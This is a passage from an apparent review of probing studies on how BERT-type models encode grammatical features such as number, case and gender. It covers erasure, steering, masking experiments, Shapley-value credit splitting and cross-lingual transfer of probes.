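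They then erased number by repeated projection at one layer and one position at a time, either the subject noun or the masked verb, and let the later layers run as usual. Erasing number required removing at most 70 directions, compared with 585 for detailed parts of speech. The table shows how many percentage points BERT's accuracy on agreement fell.

| Layer where number was erased | Erased at the noun | Erased at the masked verb |
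|---|---|---|
| Embedding layer | 32 | 4 |
| 2 | 27 | 1 |
| 4 | 28 | 1 |
| 6 | 22 | 1 |
| 7 | 9 | 0 |
| 8 | 4 | 0 |
| 9 | 0 | 9 |
| 10 | 0 | 29 |
| 11 | 0 | 33 |
| 12 | 0 | 23 |

Deleting the same number of random directions lowered accuracy by at most one point, except at the embedding layer, where it lowered accuracy by six points at the noun and three at the masked verb. The drops in the table therefore come from the particular directions that the probes found. This is strong evidence that BERT uses a linear encoding of grammatical number.

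The table also shows when the information moves. Erasing number at the noun does the most harm in the early layers, before the information has spread to the rest of the sentence, and no harm by layer 9. At the masked verb, erasing number matters only from layer 9 on.

The results at layers 7 and 8 show how such tests can be misread. A probe can detect number at the masked verb in these layers, but erasing it there doesn't lower accuracy, evidently because later layers restore it from other words. A researcher who had tested only that position at layer 8 might have concluded that BERT doesn't use number. Erasing number at the noun at layer 8 lowers accuracy by only four points, so by then it must be available in more than one place.

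#### Separate encodings for nouns and verbs

A probe's weights define a direction in the vector space, so we can compare the directions of two probes. In the first six layers, the probe for nouns pointed in roughly the opposite direction from the probe for verbs. In later layers, the two were nearly perpendicular. One likely reason for the early opposition is that the English ending *-s* marks plural nouns but singular verbs.

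Lasri and colleagues tested whether the model's noun and verb encodings are separate. Deleting the verb directions from the noun's vector did not hurt agreement, and neither did deleting the noun directions from the masked verb's vector. This also suggests that deleting directions by projection does not damage the vectors in general.

They also trained a probe on nouns and verbs together. It predicted grammatical number perfectly from nouns, verbs and even masked verbs. Deleting the probe's directions at the noun impaired agreement, but deleting them at the masked verb had little effect. So a probe can be perfectly accurate without identifying the encoding that the model relies on.

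Datasets like that of Torroba Hennigen and colleagues put nouns and verbs into one task. A single probe for both may learn a compromise that separates the labels well but corresponds to nothing that BERT uses.

#### The route through other words

In each layer, a mechanism called attention determines how much each word's new vector takes from the vectors of the other words. Lasri and colleagues set some of these amounts to zero to find out how information about grammatical number gets from the noun to the verb.

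Cutting the direct connection from the noun to the masked verb in a single layer had almost no effect. Cutting it throughout layers 6 to 10 lowered accuracy by about 10 points, close to the maximum for this kind of cut. But preventing every word from taking information from the noun lowered accuracy by up to 40 points, with the greatest effect in layers 2 to 8. Most of the information therefore seems to travel through other words. In the example sentence, *holds* also agrees with *boy*, so it would be a natural intermediary.

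The second cut is much blunter than the first because it blocks all information from the noun to the other words, including its meaning, and even prevents the noun from attending to itself. The 40-point effect may therefore overstate how much depends on number alone. The small effect of the first, direct cut is firmer evidence that information about number can travel by another route.

These experiments cover one feature in one language and one model. Other features could be tested in the same way if another word depends on them. Finnish case is one example, because *tätä* ("this") has to match *taloa* ("house") in *tätä taloa*. English tense is harder to test this way, since no other word has to take a particular form to match it, and *yesterday* is only a loose clue.

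### Steering a word from one inflection to another

Instead of erasing a feature, a researcher can try to change its value. Li and Subramani, whose probes read inflection accurately at nearly every layer, did this with pairs of inflectional categories. To turn past-tense verbs into *-ing* forms, they averaged the vectors of each group and took the difference *v* between the two averages. They then added a multiple of it to the vector of a word such as *jumped*:

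$$h' = h + \lambda v$$

With *λ* = 5, most models showed large shifts toward the new category. One exception was DeBERTa V3, where steering suddenly became less effective about three quarters of the way through the layers. Steering was also weaker in models that compress their vectors into a few dimensions in the middle layers, although probes remained accurate in those layers.

Li and Subramani measured success by how often their own linear probe now ranked *-ing* above the past tense. They didn't measure what the model then predicted, which they list as a limitation. The experiment therefore shows that a researcher can control the probe's output, but not that the model uses the same direction.

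In fact, an accurate linear probe makes this kind of success likely. Let *m(h)* be the probe's score for *-ing* minus its score for the past tense. Because the scores are linear, steering changes this margin by a fixed amount:

$$m(h + \lambda v) = m(h) + \lambda\,(\bar{m}_{ing} - \bar{m}_{past})$$

The two terms in brackets are the average margins of the two groups. If the probe is accurate, the first is normally positive and the second negative, so *v* pushes every word toward *-ing*. With *λ* = 1, the average past-tense verb has the same margin as the average *-ing* form, and *λ* = 5 pushes it much farther. This would happen even if no later layer used the direction.

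A test of use would pass the altered vector through the remaining layers and check whether the model's predictions change. For example, steering *boy* toward the plural should make BERT assign a higher probability to *go* than to *goes*. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review of research on the internal workings of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) accept steering as evidence of causal influence when it changes a model's behavior. They add that it doesn't reveal the whole mechanism, since an intervention can affect several features at once or work through an unintended route.

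### What erasure leaves behind and what it damages

Erasure can remove too much or too little. It can remove too little because projection deletes only what linear probes can find. Elazar and colleagues erased broad parts of speech from the first seven layers of BERT, one layer at a time, and trained new probes on the layers that followed. With unmasked words, these probes were only about 6 to 13 points less accurate than before. The later layers had evidently recovered most of the property, either from nonlinear traces or from other words. So even if erasing a property doesn't hurt the model's performance, the model may still be using what remains.

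Removing a label from the vectors can also remove too much, because a probe may rely on anything that correlates with the label. For example, a verb's position in the sentence correlates with its grammatical role, so deleting one may damage the other. Elazar and colleagues tried to check for this by adding the correct label back to each vector and retraining the output layer. Word prediction accuracy rose from 12 to 93 percent for detailed parts of speech, but reached only 74 percent for relations to the head. Recovery suggests that the missing label accounts for the damage but doesn't prove it, because the retrained layer could also have learned new ways to use the remaining information.

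Levy, Goldman and Tsarfaty (2023), in *Is Probing All You Need?*, object to using probes to judge whether erasure has worked. They recommend indicator tasks, which query the vectors directly and involve no training. Their indicator for morphology is a puzzle with two odd ones out. In the set *walked, hiked, strolling, bumped*, *strolling* has a different ending and *bumped* has a different kind of meaning. A program picks the word whose vector is least similar to the others. If the vectors no longer contain morphology, it should rarely pick *strolling*.

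They erased tense, gender, number, person, case and verb form from the vectors of BERT-type models for English, Spanish and Hebrew, and compared two procedures. The stepwise procedure erases one feature and then looks for the next in the altered vectors. The joint procedure finds the directions for every feature in the original vectors and deletes them all at the end. These are the English results:

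| Measure | Original vectors | Stepwise erasure | Joint erasure | Ideal result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe's average F1 score | 92.8 | 46.4 | 64.2 | 37.5 |
| Picks the word with the odd ending | 9.4% | 20.2% | 3.6% | 0.2% |
| Picks the word with the odd meaning | 77.5% | 41.1% | 88.7% | 87.8% |

The ideal F1 score is what random guessing would achieve. Levy and colleagues obtained the ideal for the puzzle by replacing every word with its dictionary form. Stepwise erasure removed more morphology than joint erasure when measured by the probe, but joint erasure was far better when measured by the puzzle. The other two languages showed the same contradiction.

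The puzzle results don't prove that stepwise erasure left more morphology in place. Random guessing would pick the odd ending 25 percent of the time, so the rise from 9 to 20 percent may only mean that the choices had become more random. The sharp fall in the last row is consistent with this explanation. The two tests also use different vectors, since the probe labels words in their sentences, while the puzzle averages each word's vectors over all its occurrences.

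Even so, the puzzle showed serious damage to word meaning that the probe's score did not show. This is a problem for any test that erases a feature and observes the effect on the model, because if the same projection also damages meaning, worse predictions are no longer evidence that the model used the feature. Lasri and colleagues have a good answer to this in their own case, because deleting the directions for the wrong part of speech left agreement intact.

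Levy and colleagues found a similar disagreement when they erased gender stereotypes from English BERT. A linear probe's accuracy at separating stereotypically male from stereotypically female words fell from almost 100 percent to 49 percent. But the correlation between a word's bias and that of its neighbors fell only from 0.64 to 0.60, so words with a given bias still had many neighbors with the same bias. They want researchers to report an indicator task alongside probes, which remain the natural way to test for linear separation.

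### When a vector represents a feature

Researchers often write that a model "represents" number or tense when a probe can predict it. Philosophers usually require more. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, gives four conditions that are together sufficient for an internal state to represent a feature. The state contains information about the feature, and the system can exploit that information. Doing so enables behavior related to the feature that stays stable under small changes in circumstances. The state is also a working part of the mechanism that produces this behavior.

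Yetman illustrates the conditions with a street map of Toronto. If its owner could use the map only to soak up spilled milk, it would still contain information about the streets, but the owner couldn't exploit that information. The map also contains information about the ink the printer had available, but it doesn't represent the ink, because nothing the owner does with the map relates to the ink.

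Probing accuracy is evidence only for the first condition. Any mutual information above zero satisfies that condition, so even mBERT with random weights would meet it. The erasure experiments on agreement are evidence for the other three. Removing grammatical number from BERT's vectors makes the model worse at choosing verb forms. BERT's success on sentences with distracting nouns such as *keys* suggests that the behavior is fairly stable.

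Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, sets three criteria for representation that are meant to be tested with probes and related methods. A pattern of activity must contain information about a property, the system must use that information for a particular task, and the pattern must be able to misrepresent the property. For example, the vector for *boy* would misrepresent the word's number if it were on the plural side and this caused BERT to choose *go* after *the boy*.

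To test this last criterion, a researcher would have to move the vector to the wrong side, not just erase number, and see whether the model makes the corresponding mistake. In the two-dimensional example, subtracting twice the part along *θ* moves *boys* from (2, 1) to (−0.4, −2.2), which changes its score from 10 to −10.

Yetman rejects the third criterion because a representation doesn't explain success or failure by itself. Someone who consistently held an accurate map the wrong way round would get lost, but would still have a map. Harding also ties a representation to one task, so the agreement experiments would show only that BERT represents number for the purpose of agreement, whereas Yetman wants a representation to explain behavior across many tasks. For number, these might include choosing between *this* and *these*, or between *it* and *they*.

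Neither account implies that a model knows what it represents. Yetman explicitly leaves open whether a model's representations amount to knowledge or understanding. Someone could therefore accept that BERT represents number and still deny that it knows any grammar.

### The position in 2026

The central claim of this view is now widely accepted. Barez and colleagues write that accurate probing establishes that information is present, but not that the model uses it. They recommend probes for comparing layers, checking whether a model encodes sensitive information, and finding hypotheses to test by intervention. They also warn against concluding from low accuracy that a property is absent.

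They are almost as cautious about erasure. If a model performs just as well after erasure, it may have a second copy of the information or another way to compute the answer, as BERT seems to have in its middle layers. They therefore also describe activation patching, in which a researcher runs the model on two inputs and transfers part of a vector from one run to the other. With "The boy ___" and "The boys ___", the researcher would replace only the part of the noun's vector that lies along the probe's directions. If BERT then switched from *goes* to *go*, the transferred part would be enough to change the verb. Erasure can't show this because it only tests whether the model can do the task without the information.

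For some purposes, though, the information only needs to be present in the vectors. Ravichander and colleagues point out that probing is informative when another system will use the vectors later. For example, a tagger trained on mBERT's vectors can use the case information in them whether or not mBERT uses it.

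## Whether the label is read from the word itself or from its context

The information a probe needs to label a word correctly can come from the word itself or from its context. In Finnish *talossa* ("in the house"), the ending marks the case. In German *den Mann*, the noun has the same form as in *der Mann*, and only the article shows that the case is accusative. mBERT's vector for a word can reflect both the word and its neighbors, so a correct label does not show which of them supplied the information.

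Proponents of the four views give different weight to the word itself and its context. Skeptics worry most about word endings, because a probe can learn them from its own training words. For those who measure information, only context can add to a word-type baseline. Tests of whether a model uses a feature often rely on agreement, which always involves another word. The claim that pre-training teaches morphology is more impressive if the model infers the case of *Mann* from *den*. But the vector for *Mann* might contain little more than a trace of *den*, leaving the probe to learn what *den* indicates about case.

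### Hiding and shuffling words

Acs and colleagues tested both sources by altering the sentences in their 247 tasks. They replaced the target word with the mask symbol, or masked the two words before it, the two after it, or all four. They also tried shuffling the sentence while leaving the target visible. For each change, they altered the training and test sentences in the same way and trained a new probe, so that it could adapt to what was missing. The last column of the table is the difference between mBERT and the character LSTM, the small network that learns only from the 2,000 training items.

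| Change to the sentence | mBERT | XLM-RoBERTa | Character LSTM | mBERT's lead over the LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.4 | 91.8 | 85.0 | 5.4 |
| Target masked | 75.8 | 80.0 | 60.2 | 15.6 |
| Two words before it masked | 88.4 | 90.3 | 84.2 | 4.2 |
| Two words after it masked | 89.1 | 90.9 | 85.1 | 4.0 |
| Two words on each side masked | 86.0 | 87.9 | 83.8 | 2.2 |
| Words shuffled | 84.6 | 86.1 | 83.4 | 1.2 |

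Masking the target word lowers accuracy by far the most, but mBERT still scores about 35 points above the majority baseline of 41 percent, compared with 49 points when the target is visible. The embedding layer, which has no access to context, scores 39 points above the baseline. The two gains add up to far more than 49 points because much of the information is available from both the word and its context. In *des guten Mannes* ("of the good man"), for example, all three words mark the genitive, so a probe can identify the case without any one of them.

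A small drop after masking therefore doesn't show that the original probe ignored the masked words, because the retrained probe may rely on other information instead. The results for neighboring words fit this explanation. Masking two words on one side lowers mBERT's accuracy by 2.0 or 1.3 points, depending on the side, but masking both sides lowers it by 4.4, more than the two losses combined. Words on one side can apparently make up for some of what is lost on the other.

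The last column is more informative about pre-training. mBERT's lead over the LSTM almost triples when the target is masked, and mostly disappears when the target is visible but its neighbors are masked or shuffled. Both networks are tested on the same altered sentences, so the regularities of the languages alone can't explain the difference. Much of the benefit of pre-training seems to come from better use of nearby words.

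Two things complicate this comparison. mBERT was trained to fill in masked words, whereas the LSTM has to learn what the mask symbol means from 2,000 sentences. Shuffled text is unlike anything in mBERT's training and may distort its vectors for reasons other than lost context. Masking the neighbors avoids the second problem, and the lead also falls by more than half in that test.

Context helps a lot even though only 6.5 percent of words in the treebanks are ambiguous. No target word occurs in both training and test, so a form that is unambiguous to a speaker of the language can still be new to the probe. A neighboring article or preposition that appeared often in training may then be easier for the probe to use than an unfamiliar ending.

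The effects also depend on the part of speech. Accuracy on verb tasks depends almost entirely on the verb's own form, and shuffling hardly affects it. Masking neighboring words lowers accuracy most for proper nouns, which Acs and colleagues attribute to names that do not inflect, at least in Slavic languages. For gender and number in adjectives, neither masking the target nor shuffling lowers accuracy much. An adjective agrees with its noun in both, so the sentence usually shows them twice.

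### Finnish endings and Hindi postpositions

Case tasks show the contrast between word and context best. Hugging Face's *Finnish grammatical case detection*, the description of a program that labels Finnish cases, lists fourteen case forms of *talo* ("house"). All are different, so a probe can identify the case from the ending alone. Accordingly, masking neighboring words had almost no effect on case accuracy in the dataset's Uralic languages (Finnish, Estonian and Hungarian). Across all tasks in these languages, masking the target word lowered accuracy by more than a fifth, while shuffling made little difference.

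Hindi and Urdu show the opposite pattern. Masking the two words after the target lowered accuracy on case by more than 20 percent, while masking the two words before it had almost no effect. Across all tasks in these languages, masking the target changed accuracy little, and shuffling lowered it more than in any other language family.

Acs and colleagues first suggest that the word order of Hindi and Urdu is too complicated for the models, but their later explanation is much better. Both languages have postpositions, which are like English prepositions but follow the noun. A noun takes the oblique case only when a postposition governs it. Hindi *ghar* means "house", and *ghar mẽ* means "in the house". The noun has the same form in both, so *mẽ* is the only sign of the oblique. With an adjective, as in *baṛe ghar mẽ* ("in the big house"), the postposition is two words after the adjective.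 Masking the two words that follow the noun or adjective therefore removes the postposition in both examples.

The form *ghar* doesn't show its case, so a model's failure to identify the case from the word alone isn't evidence of a weakness in the model. The same alteration therefore tests different things in different languages, and the size of a drop in accuracy depends at least as much on where a language marks a feature as on what the model has learned.

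Acs and colleagues also grouped the languages automatically by how much each alteration affected each task. Related languages tended to end up together, and Finnish, Estonian and Hungarian formed a strong group with Basque and Turkish. Part of this grouping may be an artifact, because the program filled in missing tasks with the average over the other languages. Those five languages have no gender tasks, so they all received the same gender values, which makes them look more alike. The Hindi and Urdu pair is harder to explain this way, because both languages have gender.

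### How Shapley values divide the credit

Masking one group of words at a time gives misleading results when different words give the same information about the label. Shapley values, from cooperative game theory, divide the credit for accuracy among the positions in the sentence, treating each position as a player. The method reveals the positions one by one, records how much each adds to the accuracy, and averages this over every possible order.

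Here is an invented task with three positions: the word before the target (*L*), the target (*T*) and the word after it (*R*). The accuracy is 50 percent when all three are masked and 90 percent when all are visible. For the other combinations it is:

| Visible positions | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| *L* | 66 |
| *T* | 80 |
| *R* | 54 |
| *L* and *T* | 86 |
| *L* and *R* | 68 |
| *T* and *R* | 86 |

If *L* comes first, it raises accuracy from 50 to 66 and gets 16 points. If it comes after *T*, it raises accuracy only from 80 to 86 and gets 6, because the target has already supplied some of the same information. There are six possible orders:

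| Order | Points for *L* | Points for *T* | Points for *R* |
|---|---|---|---|
| *L*, *T*, *R* | 16 | 20 | 4 |
| *L*, *R*, *T* | 16 | 22 | 2 |
| *T*, *L*, *R* | 6 | 30 | 4 |
| *T*, *R*, *L* | 4 | 30 | 6 |
| *R*, *L*, *T* | 14 | 22 | 4 |
| *R*, *T*, *L* | 4 | 32 | 4 |
| Average | 10 | 26 | 4 |

The averages add up to the full 40 points, of which the target accounts for 65 percent, the preceding word 25 percent and the following word 10 percent.

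For *n* positions, the same average can be written as a sum over the sets *S* of other positions that might already be visible when position *i* is revealed:

$$\varphi_i = \sum_{S} \frac{|S|!\,(n-1-|S|)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S+i) - v(S)\bigr]$$

Here *v(S)* is the value when only the positions in *S* are visible, *S* + *i* is *S* with position *i* added, and |*S*| is the number of positions in *S*. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the positions in *S* come before *i*.

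#### Two corrections to the published account

The formula for *v(S)* that Acs and colleagues print has a mistake. They write that the value should be 0 when everything is masked and 100 when everything is visible, but their formula subtracts the scaled accuracy from 100 and so gives the reverse. The version that matches their description is

$$v(S) = 100 \cdot \frac{\mathrm{Acc}_S - \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{all masked}}}{\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{none masked}} - \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{all masked}}}$$

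The printed formula would give every Shapley value the opposite sign and make the total −100. The published results are mostly positive and add up to 100, so the mistake is probably only in the text.

They also state that adding two positions to a group improves it by exactly the sum of their Shapley values, which is not true in general. In the invented task, *L* and *R* have values of 10 and 4 points, but revealing just those two raises accuracy by 18 points, not 14. The values are only guaranteed to add up to the gain in accuracy when all the positions are revealed.

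The difference matters for the real results too. For mBERT, the context gets 41 percent of the credit and the target word gets 59 percent, but a probe without the target loses only about 30 percent of its improvement over the baseline, going by the averages in the masking experiment. When the word and its context both show the label, a Shapley value divides the credit between them, although either might have been enough.

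### Nine positions around the target

Acs and colleagues used nine positions: the target, the three words on each side of it, everything farther to the left and everything farther to the right. Each position can be visible or masked, which makes 2⁹ = 512 combinations for each task, or 126,464 for all 247 tasks. They therefore ran each combination once instead of averaging ten runs. These are the average shares of the credit, in percent:

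| Model | Target | All preceding words | All following words |
|---|---|---|---|
| mBERT | 58.9 | 24.3 | 16.7 |
| XLM-RoBERTa | 54.4 | 27.0 | 18.6 |
| Character LSTM | 79.0 | 15.7 | 5.3 |

The target word gets more than half of the credit in all three models, and the LSTM relies on it most. The LSTM's greater reliance on the target agrees with the masking results, where pre-training mainly improved the use of context. Nearby words matter much more than distant ones, and in both pre-trained models all the words more than three places away together get only about 11 percent of the credit.

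The target word gets the most credit in 219 of the 247 tasks. The word just before it gets the most in 16 tasks, the word just after it in 11, and the second word after it in one, Hindi adjective case. The Hindi result fits phrases like *baṛe ghar mẽ*, where the postposition is the second word after the adjective.

The same pattern appears in Hindi proper nouns, where the following word gets most of the credit. Acs and colleagues print two conflicting sets of figures for Hindi, perhaps from different models. For proper nouns, the next word's share is 65 percent in one set and about 72 in the other. For adjectives, the share of the second word after the adjective is 82 percent in one set and 59 in the other. Both sets support the postposition explanation, because these shares are far above the averages over all tasks, which are 10 percent for the first following word and 3 percent for the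 second.

The target's own share for Hindi proper nouns is −12 percent, so on average, revealing the name made the probe less accurate. A likely reason is that the probe learned accidental links between training names and cases, which did not hold for the new names in the test.

For German noun case, the preceding word, usually an article, gets more credit than the noun. But an article such as *der* often identifies the case only in combination with the noun's gender. The two words are then informative only as a pair, and a Shapley value splits the benefit equally between them. The noun therefore gets credit for revealing its gender, even when its form shows nothing about case.

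Probes for noun case in Arabic and Irish also rely more on the preceding word than on the noun's own form. Acs and colleagues connect this to the two languages' verb-first word order, and note that a preceding verb or preposition partly determines case in Arabic. For Czech adjectives, the best guide to gender is the next word, which is usually the noun.

A task's language nevertheless predicts how the credit is distributed less well than its feature or part of speech does. Acs and colleagues measured the distance between two tasks by adding up the differences between their shares at all nine positions. Tasks in one language were on average 0.37 from that language's mean pattern, while tasks for one feature, such as case, were 0.25 from the feature's mean, and tasks for one part of speech were 0.26 from theirs. The pattern for Hindi verbs may therefore be closer to the pattern for French verbs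 than to the one for Hindi nouns.

### Why preceding words get more credit

Acs and colleagues were most surprised that preceding words get about 45 percent more credit than following ones. Nothing in mBERT or XLM-RoBERTa favors either direction. They conclude that, as a general tendency of language, grammatical features spread forward in a sentence more often than backward.

Preceding words get more credit in 172 of the 247 tasks. Acs and colleagues report a p-value of 6.26 × 10⁻⁵ from a sign test, which calculates how often a split at least this uneven would occur if each task were a fair coin toss. The correct p-value for 172 out of 247 is about 6 × 10⁻¹⁰, so if the test is appropriate, the reported figure understates the evidence.

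It isn't quite appropriate, because the tasks are not independent. Tasks in one language share sentences and grammar, and the ten Slavic languages alone supply 79 tasks. If the same proportion held when counting each language once, the result would be 29 languages out of 42, with a p-value of about 0.02. Counting each of the ten language groups once would give seven out of ten, with a p-value of 0.34. These are only illustrations, but they show how much the strength of the evidence depends on what counts as an independent case.

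The choice of languages could also produce the asymmetry. Most languages in the dataset are European and put articles and prepositions before the noun, where they help to show its case, number or gender. Hindi and Urdu put the corresponding words after the noun, and in those two languages the asymmetry reverses for case. A dataset with more languages like Hindi, Turkish or Japanese might have a different average, and Acs and colleagues acknowledge that the result may not hold for a more balanced sample. Punctuation may also contribute, because the context after a target word often includes a full stop, which has no information about the word's case or gender.

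They offer two reasons for thinking that the models do not cause the asymmetry. First, the LSTM, which has a different design, relies even more strongly on preceding words. This is good evidence, because the LSTM was trained only on the probing sentences. Second, models with random weights show no asymmetry. This is much weaker evidence, because masking neighbors changed those models' accuracy by less than one point, and a model that hardly uses context can't rely much more on one side than the other.

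*Indirect Probing Experiments* (Hamerlik, 2024), a set of seminar slides by one of the co-authors, continued this work by comparing masking the target alone with masking both the target and a grammatically related word. Masking the subject as well lowered accuracy by a further 10.46 percent, and by 15 percent when the target was a verb. Masking an adjective that modified the target lowered accuracy by about 6 percent, and masking a determiner such as *the* lowered it by about 5 percent. These drops are roughly what one would expect if the probes benefited from agreement, since subjects agree with verbs and adjectives with nouns.

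But some of the loss may come from the model having less text, whichever words are masked. Masking a noun that modifies the target, as *president's* modifies *office*, lowered accuracy by about 6 percent in tense tasks, where no agreement rule connects the two words. Hamerlik lists the asymmetry between preceding and following words as an open question.

### Probes that learn from neighboring words

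If context makes a probe more accurate, the model may have computed the word's grammatical label, or its representation of the word may just contain enough information about the neighboring words for the probe to infer the label. Kunz and Kuhlmann (2020) argue in *Classifier Probes May Just Learn from Linear Context Features* that the usual experiments can't rule out the second possibility.

The first experiment measured how much a word's vector reveals about the words around it. A probe with 64 hidden units was trained to predict, from the English BERT's vector for one word, the word a fixed number of places away. It had 43,124 training examples and chose from a vocabulary of 8,282 words.

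| Word to identify | Accuracy at the embedding layer | Best accuracy at any layer | Best layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next word | 6–12% | 62.3% | 3 |
| Previous word | 6–12% | 51.2% | 2 |
| Two places away | 6–12% | 24.2% | 6 |
| Three places away | 5.9% | 14.7% | 5 |

A probe can therefore often identify the exact adjacent word from a vector in BERT's lower layers. Kunz and Kuhlmann consider these figures conservative because the probe's wrong answer may still be a similar word, such as another form of the same verb, which could be nearly as useful for a grammatical task.

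Acs and colleagues found that preceding words help morphological probes more than following words do. Yet the next word can be recovered from BERT's vectors more accurately than the previous one. If English BERT is a fair guide to mBERT, the asymmetry isn't due to the vectors containing a clearer record of preceding words, which is another reason to attribute it to the languages.

Kunz and Kuhlmann then propose the context-only hypothesis, under which a probe uses only the identity of the neighboring words. They want any study that claims to have found grammar in a model's vectors to be able to reject this hypothesis. Common baselines can't rule it out. Random labels test only how much a probe can memorize. Static vectors and the embedding layer contain almost no context, so a model can beat them just by recording each word's neighbors. An untrained network mixes in some context, but a trained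 one may beat it only because it preserves the neighbors in a more usable form.

Restricting the probe doesn't solve the problem either. Kunz and Kuhlmann trained probes to label the grammatical relation between two words and to decide whether one was the head of the other. If BERT's sixth layer encoded these relations directly, its advantage over the embedding layer should be biggest when the probe has few training examples. Instead, the embedding layer did better with up to 1,024 examples on the first task and 512 on the second. Kunz and Kuhlmann suspect that the probe begins with simple cues, such as the word *the*, which are easier to recognize before the model mixes in context.

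Joining ELMo's word embeddings to a copy of themselves adds no information, but it made them better than the first layer when training sets were small. How quickly a probe learns therefore depends partly on the vector's size.

The hypothesis exposes a gap in the design of the 247 morphology tasks. No target word appears in both training and test data, but context words can. A probe may see many accusative nouns after *den* in training, then recover *den* from the vector of a new noun and label that noun correctly. It would have learned the German link between *den* and the accusative from the probing data, much as another probe learns that *ssa* marks the inessive.

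The results with masked targets count against the simplest version of the hypothesis. Without the target, the character LSTM reaches only 60 percent, compared with 76 for mBERT, even though it has access to the same surrounding words and the same 2,000 labels. So mBERT must provide something beyond the spelling of the neighboring words, but this might not be a grammatical category. For instance, if mBERT's vectors for *den* and *einen* were similar, a probe could apply what it learned about one to the other, while the LSTM would have to learn each separately.

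### Separating the model from the language

The Shapley patterns of mBERT and XLM-RoBERTa are very similar. On the same task, they differ by 0.21 on average, while a typical task differs from the overall mean by 0.49. Acs and colleagues reasonably conclude from such similarities that the patterns depend more on the language than on the model. But elsewhere they attribute XLM-RoBERTa's success to "an impressive sensitivity to grammatical regularities", citing patterns like the Hindi one. Those patterns are weak evidence of such sensitivity, because Hindi puts the information about case in the postposition, and any classifier that could recognize postpositions and learn from labeled examples would rely mostly on them.

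To learn about the model, researchers can keep the sentences the same and change the network, as in the comparison with the LSTM. They can also train the probe on ordinary sentences and test it on altered ones without retraining it. This shows which words the probe relies on, because it can't learn to use other words instead. However, a masked sentence may produce vectors unlike any in the probe's training data, so some errors would come from the unfamiliar input. Replacing a word with another real word avoids most of this problem. For example, changing *der Mann* to *den Mann* should change the probe's answer from nominative to accusative.

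A stricter test would use different context words in training and testing, as the dataset already does with target words. For German case, the researcher could remove every sentence with *diesen* ("this") from the training items and then test the probe on nouns that follow *diesen*. The probe couldn't have learned from its labels what *diesen* indicates. If it still labeled *diesen Mann* as accusative, *diesen* and *den* must affect the noun's vector in similar ways. That similarity would come from pre-training, but the test wouldn't show whether the model uses it.

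Hindi can also be used to test whether a model uses the case information it encodes, since the adjective for "big" is *baṛā* before a singular *ghar* in the direct case but *baṛe* in *baṛe ghar mẽ*. A researcher could mask the adjective and check whether the model prefers *baṛe* when *mẽ* follows the noun. If erasing case from the vector for *ghar* weakened that preference, and erasing the same number of random directions did not, the model would be using case information derived from the postposition.

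## Whether probes find grammatical categories or remembered forms

If a probe labels Finnish *talossa* ("in the house") as inessive without using the neighboring words, there are several possible explanations. mBERT's vectors may group all inessive nouns together, whatever their endings, which is roughly what a grammarian means by a category. The probe may instead have learned only that words ending in *ssa* are inessive. Or mBERT may have stored the case of this particular word, as English speakers store the fact that *went* is past tense.

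English past tenses can at least partly show whether a probe relies on a suffix, stored facts about word forms, or a grammatical category, which a single regular form like *talossa* can't. A probe that relies on *-ed* would identify *walked* as past tense but not *went*. Stored facts about word forms would cover *went*, but they wouldn't settle the tense of *read*, which can be present or past. A past-tense category would cover all three verbs, as well as newly invented ones.

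### Tense on verbs and gender on nouns

Tense is an inflectional feature, while a noun's gender is a lexical one, fixed for each noun. A probe can therefore identify the tense of most unseen verbs from a few endings, but nothing in the form of the German noun *Mann* shows that it is masculine.

A gender probe can use other information to classify a noun that wasn't in its training data. Some endings indicate gender. For example, German nouns ending in *-ung*, such as *Regierung* ("government"), are feminine. An accompanying article or adjective may also show the gender. Finally, mBERT may have memorized the noun's gender during pre-training, and keeping the probe's training and test words separate doesn't prevent this.

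Results from the 247 tasks fit this difference. mBERT beat the character LSTM by only 0.2 points on gender in verbs but by 8.3 points on gender in nouns. Part of its larger lead on nouns presumably comes from what it memorized about them, though better use of articles would also widen the lead.

A model that remembers each noun's gender can still have gender as a grammatical category. Masculine is a category because a noun's gender determines the article, the adjective ending and the pronoun used with it. A probe that reads gender from the noun's vector tests only whether the vector encodes gender, not whether the model uses it to determine those other forms.

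### Probes tested on other languages

Memorized Finnish endings do not help a probe in Tagalog, so success in a new language is evidence for something more general. Shapiro and colleagues trained probes to predict all of a word's features at once, using Afrikaans, Croatian, Finnish, Hebrew, Korean, Spanish and Turkish. They then tested the same probes, without further training, on Arabic, Chinese, Marathi, Slovenian, Tagalog and Yoruba, all of which were in mBERT's training data.

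The probes recognized nouns and verbs fairly well in the new languages. A probe trained on six languages together reached an F1 score of 0.90 on Tagalog verbs, and no probe trained on one language exceeded 0.79. The probes did much worse on adjectives in Chinese, and worse still in Tagalog and Yoruba. Shapiro and colleagues conclude that mBERT has general categories of noun and verb but doesn't link adjectives in these languages with those in others. Another possible reason is that languages distinguish adjectives from verbs in different ways. In Chinese, for example, words for qualities can serve as predicates without a verb like "to be", much as verbs do.

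Some of the test sets are tiny. The Tagalog set has 292 words, so the gap between 0.90 and 0.79 depends on a small number of verbs. The Marathi set has 376 words and only one relative pronoun, so the Spanish probe's perfect score comes from finding that one word.

Transfer worked best between related languages. The Croatian probe scored 0.92 on Croatian and 0.70 on Slovenian, and the Hebrew probe scored 0.87 on Hebrew and at most 0.56 on Arabic. Croatian and Slovenian share many words, including the auxiliary *bi*, which marks the conditional in both, so the Croatian probe's score of 0.95 on the Slovenian conditional is no evidence against memorized forms. Hebrew and Arabic use different scripts, so the Arabic score, though lower, is better evidence that the probe finds grammatical categories.

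Nominative case transferred poorly, with F1 scores between 0 and 0.62. The probe trained on six languages also scored lower on the nominative than probes trained on one language. The score fell from 0.89 to 0.80 in Finnish, from 0.79 to 0.65 in Turkish and from 0.96 to 0.14 in Spanish. Shapiro and colleagues infer that mBERT doesn't represent the nominative in the same way across languages.

The collapse in Spanish may instead reflect UD's labels more than mBERT's vectors. The Spanish treebank marks the nominative only on pronouns, while the Turkish one also marks it on nouns, adjectives and verbs. A probe that had learned a general category of nominative subjects would label Spanish subject nouns as nominative too, and each of those answers would count as an error. Separate figures for precision and recall would help test this explanation, which predicts low precision but not low recall.

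These tests give better evidence that probes find general word classes than that they find inflectional categories. Part-of-speech probes transferred across unrelated languages, while most of the good results for inflection came from transfer between related languages.

### Nonsense sentences and invented words

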